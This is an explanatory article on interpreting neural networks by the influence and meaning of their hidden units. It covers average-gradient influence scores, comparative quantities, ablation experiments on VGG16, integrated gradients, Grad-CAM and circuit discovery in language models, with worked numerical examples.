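# Explaining a neural network by the influence and meaning of its hidden units

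## Hidden units, influence scores and descriptions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Some of these numbers have a large effect on a given output, and researchers can sometimes say what one of them represents, such as snow in a photograph. Explaining a network by its hidden units means finding the intermediate numbers that most affect some behaviour, then describing in words or pictures what each one represents. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method for image classifiers. Most recent work applies it to language models.

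### Layers, activations and scores

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, with one number from each of its neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the network's input.

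A hidden unit is any internal quantity of a network that a researcher can measure and change on its own. The standard example is a neuron. In an image network, a unit may also be a channel, or feature map, which responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. In a language model, it is often a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space that a second model has identified.

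The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise simply because the scores of all the other classes have fallen. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits rather than probabilities to generate images that represent a class.

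The gradient of a score with respect to a quantity is the rate at which the score changes when that quantity changes slightly. If the score is a weighted sum, the gradient with respect to each quantity in the sum is its weight. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so its gradients describe only small changes around one input and may be quite different at another.

### A network with two hidden units

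Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(2x1 + x2)

y = 4h1 + 0.1h2

Let x1 be the brightness of a pixel, x2 the brightness of the pixel to its right, and y the score for an edge that is brighter on the left. At x = (2, 1), the activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 5, so the output is y = 4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5.

The second neuron is five times as active as the first. To find out how each affects the output, we can set one to zero, leave the other unchanged and compute y again. This is the simplest form of ablation.

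| Unit | Activation | y after ablation | Fall in y | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| h2 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The less active neuron matters eight times as much because its outgoing weight is 4, while the other neuron's is 0.1. A neuron's activation doesn't show its outgoing weight.

Both the fall in y and the gradient are influence scores, meaning numbers that measure how much a unit causally affects a chosen behaviour. The two can differ. At x = (1, 2), the first neuron has an activation of 0, the second has 4, and y is 0.4. Ablating h1 now changes nothing because it is already at zero, but the gradient of y with respect to h1 is still 4. An influence score therefore depends on the unit, the input and the kind of score the researcher chooses.

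The first neuron is active only when the left pixel is brighter than the right, and its activation grows with the difference, so "left brighter than right" is a good description of what it represents. The second neuron's activation rises with the brightness of both pixels, but the left pixel has twice the weight, so "overall brightness, weighted to the left" is an adequate description.

Both descriptions are correct, but they don't show that the score depends mostly on the comparison and hardly at all on brightness. The influence scores show that h1 supplies 4 of the 4.5 points, but we need the descriptions to know that h1 compares two pixels. Using both, we can say that the score is high because the left pixel is brighter than the right.

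### Active units and influential units

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from neuroscience to units in artificial networks. A unit's receptive field is what in the input drives it, and its projective field is what it does to the output. A unit's activation reflects only its receptive field. Its contribution is the part of the output credited to it. Contributions can be negative even though activations after a ReLU cannot, so a strongly active unit may be lowering the score. Melander and colleagues computed contributions to the top logit in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

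*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) examines one neuron of this sort in the first hidden layer of a small network trained on handwritten digits. On images of a 3, the neuron is highly active but adds little to the logit for 3, although its net effect can be large and positive on the logit for 9, and large and negative on the logit for 8. There are 16,384 paths from this neuron through the next two layers to each logit. Liu and colleagues found that strong positive and strong negative paths to the logit for 3 cancel out. A contribution near zero can thus mean either that a unit has no effect or that its large positive and negative effects cancel.

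Leino and colleagues measured how much is lost when activity is used as a stand-in for influence. They kept a chosen subset of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of VGG16, another image classifier, set the rest to zero and counted how many images of a given class the reduced network still recognised. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw images, compared with 71% when neurons were chosen by influence and 21% when they were chosen by average activation. The gap was narrower for pelicans, where the three figures were 65%, 95% and 79%. They tuned the number of neurons to get the best result, so the comparison between the two selection methods is more informative than the gain over the full network. The difference was starkest in very small subsets. About 1% of the neurons, chosen by influence, could be enough to match the full network, while subsets of about that size chosen by activation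 recognised no images in any class tried.

A convincing description of a unit does not show that the unit affects the network's output. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a unit that is active on trees has a causal role or only correlates with them. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, the four whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four set to zero, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed, falling from 53.3% to 52.6%.

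That last pair of numbers helps explain a disagreement from 2018. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a unit's selectivity, meaning how strongly it favours one class over the others, was a poor guide to the harm done by removing it. In one set of networks the correlation was negative, at −0.428. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing a single unit has little effect on average accuracy, but found that it heavily damages accuracy on a few classes. The two results are compatible because a unit's influence depends on which behaviour is measured, and an average over hundreds of classes can hide the effect of removing a specialised unit such as a snow detector.

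### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a different layout from image classifiers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of blocks. Every layer in these blocks reads from the running total at each token's position and adds its result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

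A block has two parts. Attention moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on the current position alone. After the last block the model converts the stream into one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum for block i as

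r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP block.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the model. It usually means an element of the MLP block's intermediate layer. The block expands the stream into a list, often four times as long, applies a nonlinear function and projects the list back to the original size. The neurons are the elements of the list just before that projection. In models of the Llama family the list is σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x, where x is the block's input, W_gate and W_up are weight matrices, σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Unlike ReLU neurons, these can have negative activations.

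The individual coordinates of the residual stream are less natural units, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.

A language model's behaviour can be as small as making a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", a competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is". Arora and colleagues found that roughly 100 MLP neurons are enough to control this agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

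### Two things to describe

In a language model the input and the output are both text, so a description of a unit can be about either. An input-based description covers what activates the unit, and an output-based description covers how the unit affects the model's predictions. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a learned feature for which the two descriptions are very different. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. It would be hard to guess either fact from the other, but they make sense together because the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

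In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tried to steer a model's writing towards a topic by raising the activation of one learned feature. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 is strongly active on the word "primary". Raising its activation moderately did not bring the topic into the text, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the text so far had ended in "primary". Another feature promotes "hair" and its variants in the output, though those are not the tokens that activate it most. Steering with this feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

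Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 features on both input and output and found few that did well on both. Their input score is narrow, however. It counts how many of a feature's strongest triggers are also tokens that the feature promotes, so a feature that is active on finance and promotes war could get zero even if its trigger is perfectly clear. Some features do seem to lack a clear trigger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

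### From pictures to sentences

Before 2018 the two halves of the method belonged to separate lines of research on image networks. In one, Simonyan and colleagues scored pixels by taking the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, to map where a small change to the image would alter the score most. In the other, researchers visualized hidden units. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues adjusted an image step by step until it activated a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made pictures of what excites individual feature maps. They also covered parts of the input image to see which ones the classifier needed, but this test scored image regions, not feature maps. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a method for labelling units from a fixed list of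 colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes.

A pixel map shows where the evidence is but not what the network made of it. A gallery of unit pictures shows what individual units respond to, but doesn't locate the evidence behind a particular output. A network may also have many thousands of units, which makes it hard to choose which to examine. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) remark in their lecture slides *Neuron interpretation* that the interpretation of neurons is often ad hoc because nobody knows which ones to investigate. Leino and colleagues combined the two approaches by ranking the hidden units by influence, then visualising those at the top.

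Their interpretations were pictures, which the viewer had to put into words. When they asked why the network called a car a sports car and not a convertible, the most influential feature map usually highlighted the car's top. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presented MILAN, a procedure that generates the descriptions automatically. One neuron in that work is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby, a distinction that the single label "grass" would lose.

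A year later Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They scored each description by how well it accounted for the neuron's activations. Most scored badly, and a little over 1,000 reached 0.8 or more. Even those described only what activates the neuron, not its effect on the output. OpenAI, where the work was done, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or could track the number of sentences. *ADAG* (2026) describes a neuron's inputs and its effect in separate steps. A language model first reads excerpts with the activating tokens marked and describes what they have in common. It then gets a list of possible next tokens, each scored from −10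 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it, and describes the neuron's effect.

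## Stating the behaviour and the inputs to be explained

A unit's influence depends on the behaviour measured and on the input, so a ranking of units means little until the researcher has fixed both. The influence measure of Leino and colleagues has an explicit setting for each. The first, the quantity of interest, is a number computed from the network's output that represents the behaviour. The second, the distribution of interest, is a set of weighted inputs. The researcher also chooses the layer whose units will be scored.

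### The influence formula

Choosing a layer cuts the network in two. The lower part, h, turns an input x into the activations z of that layer, and the upper part, g, turns those activations into the quantity of interest:

f(x) = g(h(x))

The influence of unit j is the derivative of g with respect to that unit's activation, averaged over the distribution of interest:

χ_j(f, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

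| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | an input, such as an image |
| f(x) | the quantity of interest for that input, a single number |
| h | the part of the network from the input up to the chosen layer |
| g | the part from the chosen layer up to the quantity of interest |
| z_j | the activation of unit j in the chosen layer |
| ∂g/∂z_j | how fast the quantity changes when z_j changes slightly and the layer's other activations stay the same |
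| P(x) | the weight of x in the distribution of interest |
| χ_j(f, P) | the influence of unit j |

For a finite set of equally weighted images, the integral is an ordinary average. One runs each image through the network, computes the derivative for every unit in the layer, and averages each unit's derivatives over the images. The derivative includes the unit's effect along every path through the later layers to the output. The resulting sensitivity score measures how a slight change in the unit affects the output, not how much of the output the unit supplies.

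In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, h turns the two pixel brightnesses into h1 and h2, and g is 4h1 + 0.1h2. The derivatives of g with respect to h1 and h2 are 4 and 0.1 at every input, so those are the influences under any distribution of inputs. In a deep network the derivatives vary from input to input, so the choice of distribution matters.

### One score or the difference between two

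The simplest quantity of interest is the network's score for one class, which suits a question such as "Why did the network call this a sports car?" To ask why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible", Leino and colleagues use what they call a comparative quantity, the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible".

They tried both on VGG16, using a convolutional layer about halfway up the network. For one photograph of a sports car, when the quantity was the probability of "sports car", the two most influential units responded to a wheel and to the side of the car. With the comparative quantity, the most influential unit responded to the car's hard top. Convertibles also have wheels and sides, so only the hard top helps to tell the two classes apart.

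Some invented numbers show why the ranking changes. Suppose the layer has a wheel unit and a roof unit with these derivatives:

| Unit | Derivative of "sports car" score | Derivative of "convertible" score | Derivative of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Roof | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

The wheel unit is the most influential when the explanation covers only the "sports car" score. But it raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other almost cancels its influence, and the roof unit becomes the most influential.

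To make the pictures, Leino and colleagues used the influence measure again, this time with the unit's own activation as the quantity of interest. They measured each pixel's influence on that activation and scaled the photograph's pixels accordingly. The evidence for the roof interpretation is nine such pictures. The interpretation is plausible, but they did not switch the unit off to see whether the network would then answer "convertible".

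The TruLens software library implements the 2018 measure, and its documentation page *Quantities of Interest* lists the comparative quantity among the ready-made options. Users can also write their own function of the output, as long as it is differentiable and returns one number per input.

A probability also involves a comparison, but with all the rival classes at once. The difference of two scores names the rival.

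### One input, one class or all inputs

If the distribution of interest is a single image, the influence is the gradient at that image, and the explanation covers one decision. This is the default in TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization*. Averaging the gradient over all images of a class identifies the units the network generally relies on for that class, which Leino and colleagues call its "essence". Averaging over the whole dataset identifies units that are influential in general.

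A class average is useful only if the same units matter from one image to the next. In VGG16's first fully connected layer, ranking units by their class average worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each image. This was not true of pixels.

The distribution may also contain inputs that nobody collected. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, point out that two well-known methods are special cases of the 2018 measure. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input and averages the gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. With a black baseline, most points on that line are dimmed versions of the real image. Leino and colleagues regard this as a weakness because a network's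 behaviour is unpredictable on inputs unlike those it normally receives.

### The five axioms

Many other formulas could measure influence. Leino and colleagues defend theirs by listing properties that a measure should have and proving that only the average gradient has them. They begin with the influence of inputs and use three axioms.

Linear agreement requires each input's influence to equal its weight when the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Distributional marginality requires an input to have the same influence in two functions if their derivatives with respect to that input agree everywhere in the distribution of interest, however much the functions differ elsewhere. Distribution linearity requires the influence on a mixture of distributions to be the weighted average of the influences on its parts. For example, if 70% of the distribution is cats and 30% is dogs, the influence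 must be 0.7 times the influence on cats plus 0.3 times the influence on dogs.

The proof starts with any function f and a distribution that puts all its probability on a single point, a. It compares f with a linear function whose coefficient for each variable i is the partial derivative of f with respect to i at a. By linear agreement, the influence of variable i in the linear function is that coefficient. The two functions have the same partial derivatives at a, the only point with any probability, so by distributional marginality variable i has the same influence in f. Every distribution is a weighted mixture of single-point distributions, so by distribution linearity the influence of i under any distribution is the weighted average of the partial derivatives of f with respect to i.

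Two more axioms extend the result to hidden units. Slice invariance requires a unit to have the same influence under two different cuts of the network if it has the same activation on each input under both cuts and overwriting that activation has the same effect on the output. Preprocessing requires a hidden unit that perfectly reconstructs a missing input from the remaining ones to have the influence the input itself would have had. The second theorem is stated in terms of only these two axioms, but its proof uses the formula for inputs, so the uniqueness of the measure for hidden units depends on all five.

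The theorems show that anyone who accepts the axioms must use the average gradient, but not that everyone should accept the axioms. Much of the conclusion is already contained in one of them, linear agreement. In the two-neuron network, ablating h2 lowers the output by 0.5, whereas its weight is 0.1, so ablation violates this axiom. Yet someone who wants to know how much of the output h2 supplies would consider 0.5 the right answer. Other researchers require the scores to add up to the change in output from a baseline, which Leino and colleagues see no reason to require of a sensitivity measure. The theorems also don't help in choosing the layer, the quantity or the distribution, and an influential unit may not represent anything a person can name.

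### Effects that cancel in the average

The average gradient keeps its sign, so a unit that pushes the quantity up on some inputs and down on others can end up with an influence of zero. Take a network that scores film reviews, where a high score means a favourable review:

g = z1 × z2 + 0.1 × z3

The first unit, z1, is 1 when the review contains the word "good". The second, z2, is −1 if "not" comes before that word and 1 otherwise. The third, z3, is always 1. The derivative of g with respect to z1 is z2.

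| Review | z1 | z2 | g | Derivative for z1 | Derivative for z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was good" | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "The film was not good" | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 0.1 |

If half the reviews are of each kind, z1, the unit for "good", has an influence of 0 and ranks below z3. Yet setting z1 to zero changes the score by 1 on every review, while setting z3 to zero changes it by only 0.1.

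Averaging the absolute values of the derivatives would give z1 an influence of 1. That measure violates the linear agreement axiom, because a negative weight would give a positive influence. Within the 2018 framework, the researcher can instead change the distribution and measure influence separately for reviews with and without "not", but must first suspect that the two groups differ.

The same problem comes up when researchers pool scores over several prompts to a language model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for finding where a model stores a fact, prompts the model for one fact in several phrasings and discards any learned feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. This prevents a misleading average, but it would also discard a feature that behaves like the unit for "good".

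For the remaining features, importance depends on the pooling formula. Suppose one feature scores 4 and 4 over two phrasings, and another scores 0 and 9. Their ordinary averages are 4 and 4.5. *Circuit-Diff* reports two other kinds of average. The first averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives 4 and 2.25 and so favours the feature that recurs. The second averages the squares of the scores and takes the square root, which gives 4 and about 6.4 and so favours the feature with one strong effect.

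### Keeping only the influential neurons

The experiment that kept only some neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer working also tested the influence measure. Leino and colleagues call each reduced network an expert. The quantity of interest was the network's output for one class, and the distribution was the images of that class. They kept a number of neurons with the largest positive influence and a number with the most negative.

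They then treated each expert as a yes-or-no classifier, which answers yes when the chosen class gets the highest score. Recall is the share of the class's images that it recognises. The chainsaw and pelican figures belong to a set of five classes:

| Class | Recall, full network | Recall, neurons kept by influence | Recall, neurons kept by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
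| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Choosing neurons by influence worked best in all five classes. Precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, was 1.0 throughout, so the experts did not gain recall by answering yes to everything. It seems that the full network often had enough evidence to identify a chainsaw, but neurons supporting other classes outweighed it.

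Leino and colleagues tuned the numbers of positive and negative neurons with a parameter sweep. For one randomly chosen class, they report the full grid of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The full network scored 0.69. The 32 neurons with the largest positive influence, less than 1% of the layer, scored 0.84 alone. The best score was 0.94, with 512 positive and 512 negative neurons. Experts whose neurons were chosen by activation needed at least half the layer's neurons to match the full network.

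The paper doesn't mention a separate set of images for choosing the numbers, so the best recall figures are probably somewhat too high. It also has no comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

### Logit differences on paired sentences

Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but researchers usually try to explain the choice between just two. Lu and colleagues applied the 2018 framework to BERT, a language model that fills in a missing word. To explain why BERT puts "is" rather than "are" in "she ___ happy", they subtracted the logit for "are" from the logit for "is".

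Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use log probabilities instead. With y for a logit and Z for the total by which softmax divides, the two quantities turn out to be the same:

log p(is) − log p(are) = (y_is − log Z) − (y_are − log Z) = y_is − y_are

The distribution of interest is usually a set of paired sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Arora and colleagues averaged their scores over 300 pairs for each type of sentence and tested the chosen neurons on 40 others. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) chose neurons using 400 pairs of the form "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and tested them on 192 others.

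Yao and colleagues subtract the log probability of the wrong verb from that of the right one, so the direction of the subtraction changes with the subject. A neuron that favours "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one therefore gets a positive score on both kinds of sentence. If the quantity were always "is" minus "are", its scores would have opposite signs and could average to zero. Under the right-minus-wrong measure, a neuron that favours "is" regardless of the subject gets a positive score on singular sentences and a negative score on plural ones, so its scores tend to cancel. This is useful because such a neuron has nothing to do with agreement. Early in training, the models that Yao and colleagues studied favoured singular verbs whatever the subject.

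A language model also has a separate activation for each neuron at each token. When all the sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues average a unit's effects over examples separately at each position, since the second word, for example, always has the same role. For other text, they first sum a unit's effects over all positions and then average over examples.

The quantity to be explained is sometimes better defined by the model's own answers than by the correct ones. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) deals with formats in which the model gets most of its arithmetic wrong. Scores based on the correct answer would pick out units that could produce it, but these may not be the units the model uses. The study therefore records the model's own answers to a pair of prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =" and measures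 how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

When a question has several wrong answers, comparing the correct answer with only one of them may not be enough. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options and compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. Some parts of a model help mainly by lowering the logits of the wrong options, and measuring only the correct option's logit would miss them.

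Logit differences are still the usual choice in late 2026. *Beyond Patching* (2026) measures the size of an effect as the change in logit difference between an original and an altered prompt. If an answer is several tokens long, as some country names are, only its first token counts, so the explanation covers only how the model starts the answer.

### The top logits on one prompt

Many behaviours have no natural opposite, and a researcher may have only one prompt to work with. For such cases, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest next-token logits as the quantity of interest, and keep each neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of that sum. The researcher can then ask what produced the model's leading candidates without naming a rival answer in advance.

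The sum of the top five logits is convenient, but it can misrepresent a neuron's effect on the output. Adding the same amount to every logit raises this sum but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a neuron that does only this would get a high score without affecting what the model writes. Conversely, a neuron that raises one of the top five logits by 2 and lowers another by 2 adds nothing to the sum, although it changes the difference between them by 4.

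*ADAG* also selects neurons by the sum of the top five logits. Its separate scores for each of the five tokens can keep neurons with opposite effects in different groups, but they can't recover a neuron that the sum has already excluded.

### Inputs that call for different mechanisms

Averaging over a distribution makes sense if the network handles all its inputs in roughly the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao tested what happens when it does not in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They looked for circuits, small sets of a model's parts and connections that are supposed to produce a behaviour. The two tasks were addition and recalling which object was in which box after a text such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C."

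They found one circuit for each task and a third for an equal mixture of the two. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that remains when the circuit works and everything outside it is ablated. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Inputs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
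| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, so the model evidently uses a different mechanism for each. The circuit from the mixture scores well on both tasks, so a researcher couldn't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms.

A single task can have the same problem. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by asking about the first object in the text or the eighth, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs, while just one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs and neither did in 7. They propose computing scores for each example, grouping examples with similar scores and averaging only within each group. This could also separate the reviews with "not" from those without it, even if nobody suspected the split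 beforehand.

However, a different list of parts doesn't always mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy a token from earlier in the text and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but those connections also worked on tokens from the other frequency ranges. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on tokens from the same range gave different circuits.

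Both studies checked circuits by running them on inputs other than those used to find them. In the copying task, Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of more than one mechanism, although comparing the circuits' lists of parts would have suggested several. Their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so they don't show whether individual neurons within a block specialise in rare or common tokens.

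## Deciding between hidden units and input attribution

After choosing which behaviour and inputs to explain, a researcher must decide where in the network to measure influence. Leino and colleagues' measure works on both the input and hidden layers. Scores for pixels or words are called an input attribution. For an image, they form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. An input attribution doesn't require describing any hidden unit, but it leaves out everything that happens between the input and the output.

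### Gradients and baselines

The simplest saliency map shows the size of the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. It can miss pixels that matter, because a network's output may stop rising once there is enough evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit.

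Their remedy is integrated gradients. With x for the input and x′ for a baseline that represents the absence of evidence, its formula is:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the quantity of interest, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in F. Integrated gradients scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and can check that the scores add up to roughly this total.

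The usual baseline is a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. An input that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it, so black pixels always score zero against a black baseline.

The summation property doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For example, suppose F = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is smaller than x2 all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", though they argue from axioms that the straight line is the natural path. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients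 Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

### What the scores leave out in the two-neuron network

In the network y = 4 × ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.1 × ReLU(2x1 + x2), the gradients at x = (2, 1) are 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 for x1 and −4 + 0.1 = −3.9 for x2. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 8.4 for x1 and −3.9 for x2, which add up to the output of 4.5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores, because the gradients are constant along the line from the baseline to x.

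The scores show that the left pixel raises the output and the right pixel lowers it. They don't show that a neuron subtracts one brightness from the other and ignores negative results. Consider a network with two neurons that never compare the pixels:

y = 4.2 × ReLU(x1) − 3.9 × ReLU(x2)

At (2, 1) this network has the same output and the same two scores as the original network. But if we swap the brightnesses, its output is −3.6, while the original's is 0.4.

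More inputs would expose that difference, but some differences would stay hidden however many inputs we tried. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions, even if their hidden units work differently. This is reasonable if the question is which inputs deserve credit, but it means that integrated gradients on inputs can't reveal which of two such mechanisms a network uses. They acknowledge that they do not address "the logic employed by the network".

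### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does use hidden units, but only to locate a region of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map gets a weight, which is the gradient of the class score y averaged over the map's Z positions:

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

A_k is the k-th feature map, and A_k,ij is its activation at row i and column j. The second line adds up the weighted maps, and the ReLU discards positions that count against the class. For VGG16, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the image.

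The weights w_k are sensitivity scores for hidden units, so Grad-CAM is similar to Leino and colleagues' method. But Grad-CAM then adds the weighted feature maps together, so the result doesn't show how much each unit contributed. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat when the class is "tiger cat", but Selvaraju and colleagues note that the coarse map doesn't show why the network chose that particular kind of cat. If one feature map detected stripes and another detected pointed ears, the highlighted area could look much the same whichever mattered.

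### Removing pixels and removing units from VGG16

Leino and colleagues compared the two approaches by removing features in order of influence and recording how fast the network's output for the predicted class fell. They either removed pixels, ranked by integrated gradients, or set neurons in the first fully connected layer to zero, ranked by their own measure. They made each ranking twice, once for each image separately and once from the average over all images of the class. They averaged the results over five randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

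The class-average ranking worked almost as well as the individual one for neurons, but much worse for pixels. This is expected, because a neuron that responds to beaks can do so in every photograph, while the pixel at a given position may show a pelican in one photograph and water in the next. The output also fell faster when neurons were removed than when pixels were, which Leino and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons correspond to highly relevant concepts.

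The second result is weaker than the first because the two removals are hard to compare. One percent of the layer is 41 neurons, each of which receives information from the whole image and sits close to the output. One percent of the image is about 500 pixels, and neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information. We would therefore expect removing neurons to have more effect per percent, even if both rankings were equally good. The two conditions also use different influence scores, so the difference between the curves doesn't come from the choice of layer alone.

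Removing pixels or neurons to measure their influence can itself distort the result. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Zero is a normal activation for a ReLU neuron, but zeroing hundreds of neurons together may also produce a state that no real image would.

A recent study of breast scans measured how much the method of removal matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches of each scan in order of their saliency and calculated the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area means that confidence fell sooner. They either painted the patches over or made the transformer's attention skip them:

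| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches skipped by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

When patches are blacked out, HiResCAM looks no better than chance and Grad-CAM barely better. When the patches are excluded from attention instead, both clearly beat a random order. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, but the comparison is about what the model relies on, not whether it is correct.

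These problems matter less for the comparison between class-average and individual rankings in VGG16, because the features and the method of removal are the same for both. That comparison supports using hidden units to explain how a network treats a whole class, but it doesn't show that pixel scores explain a single image poorly.

### Advantages of staying with the input

Input attribution explains an output in terms of words or image patches, which people can read or see for themselves. A hidden unit is only a number until someone describes what it represents, and that description can be wrong. Input attribution avoids this source of error, and the researcher doesn't have to choose which layer and units to examine.

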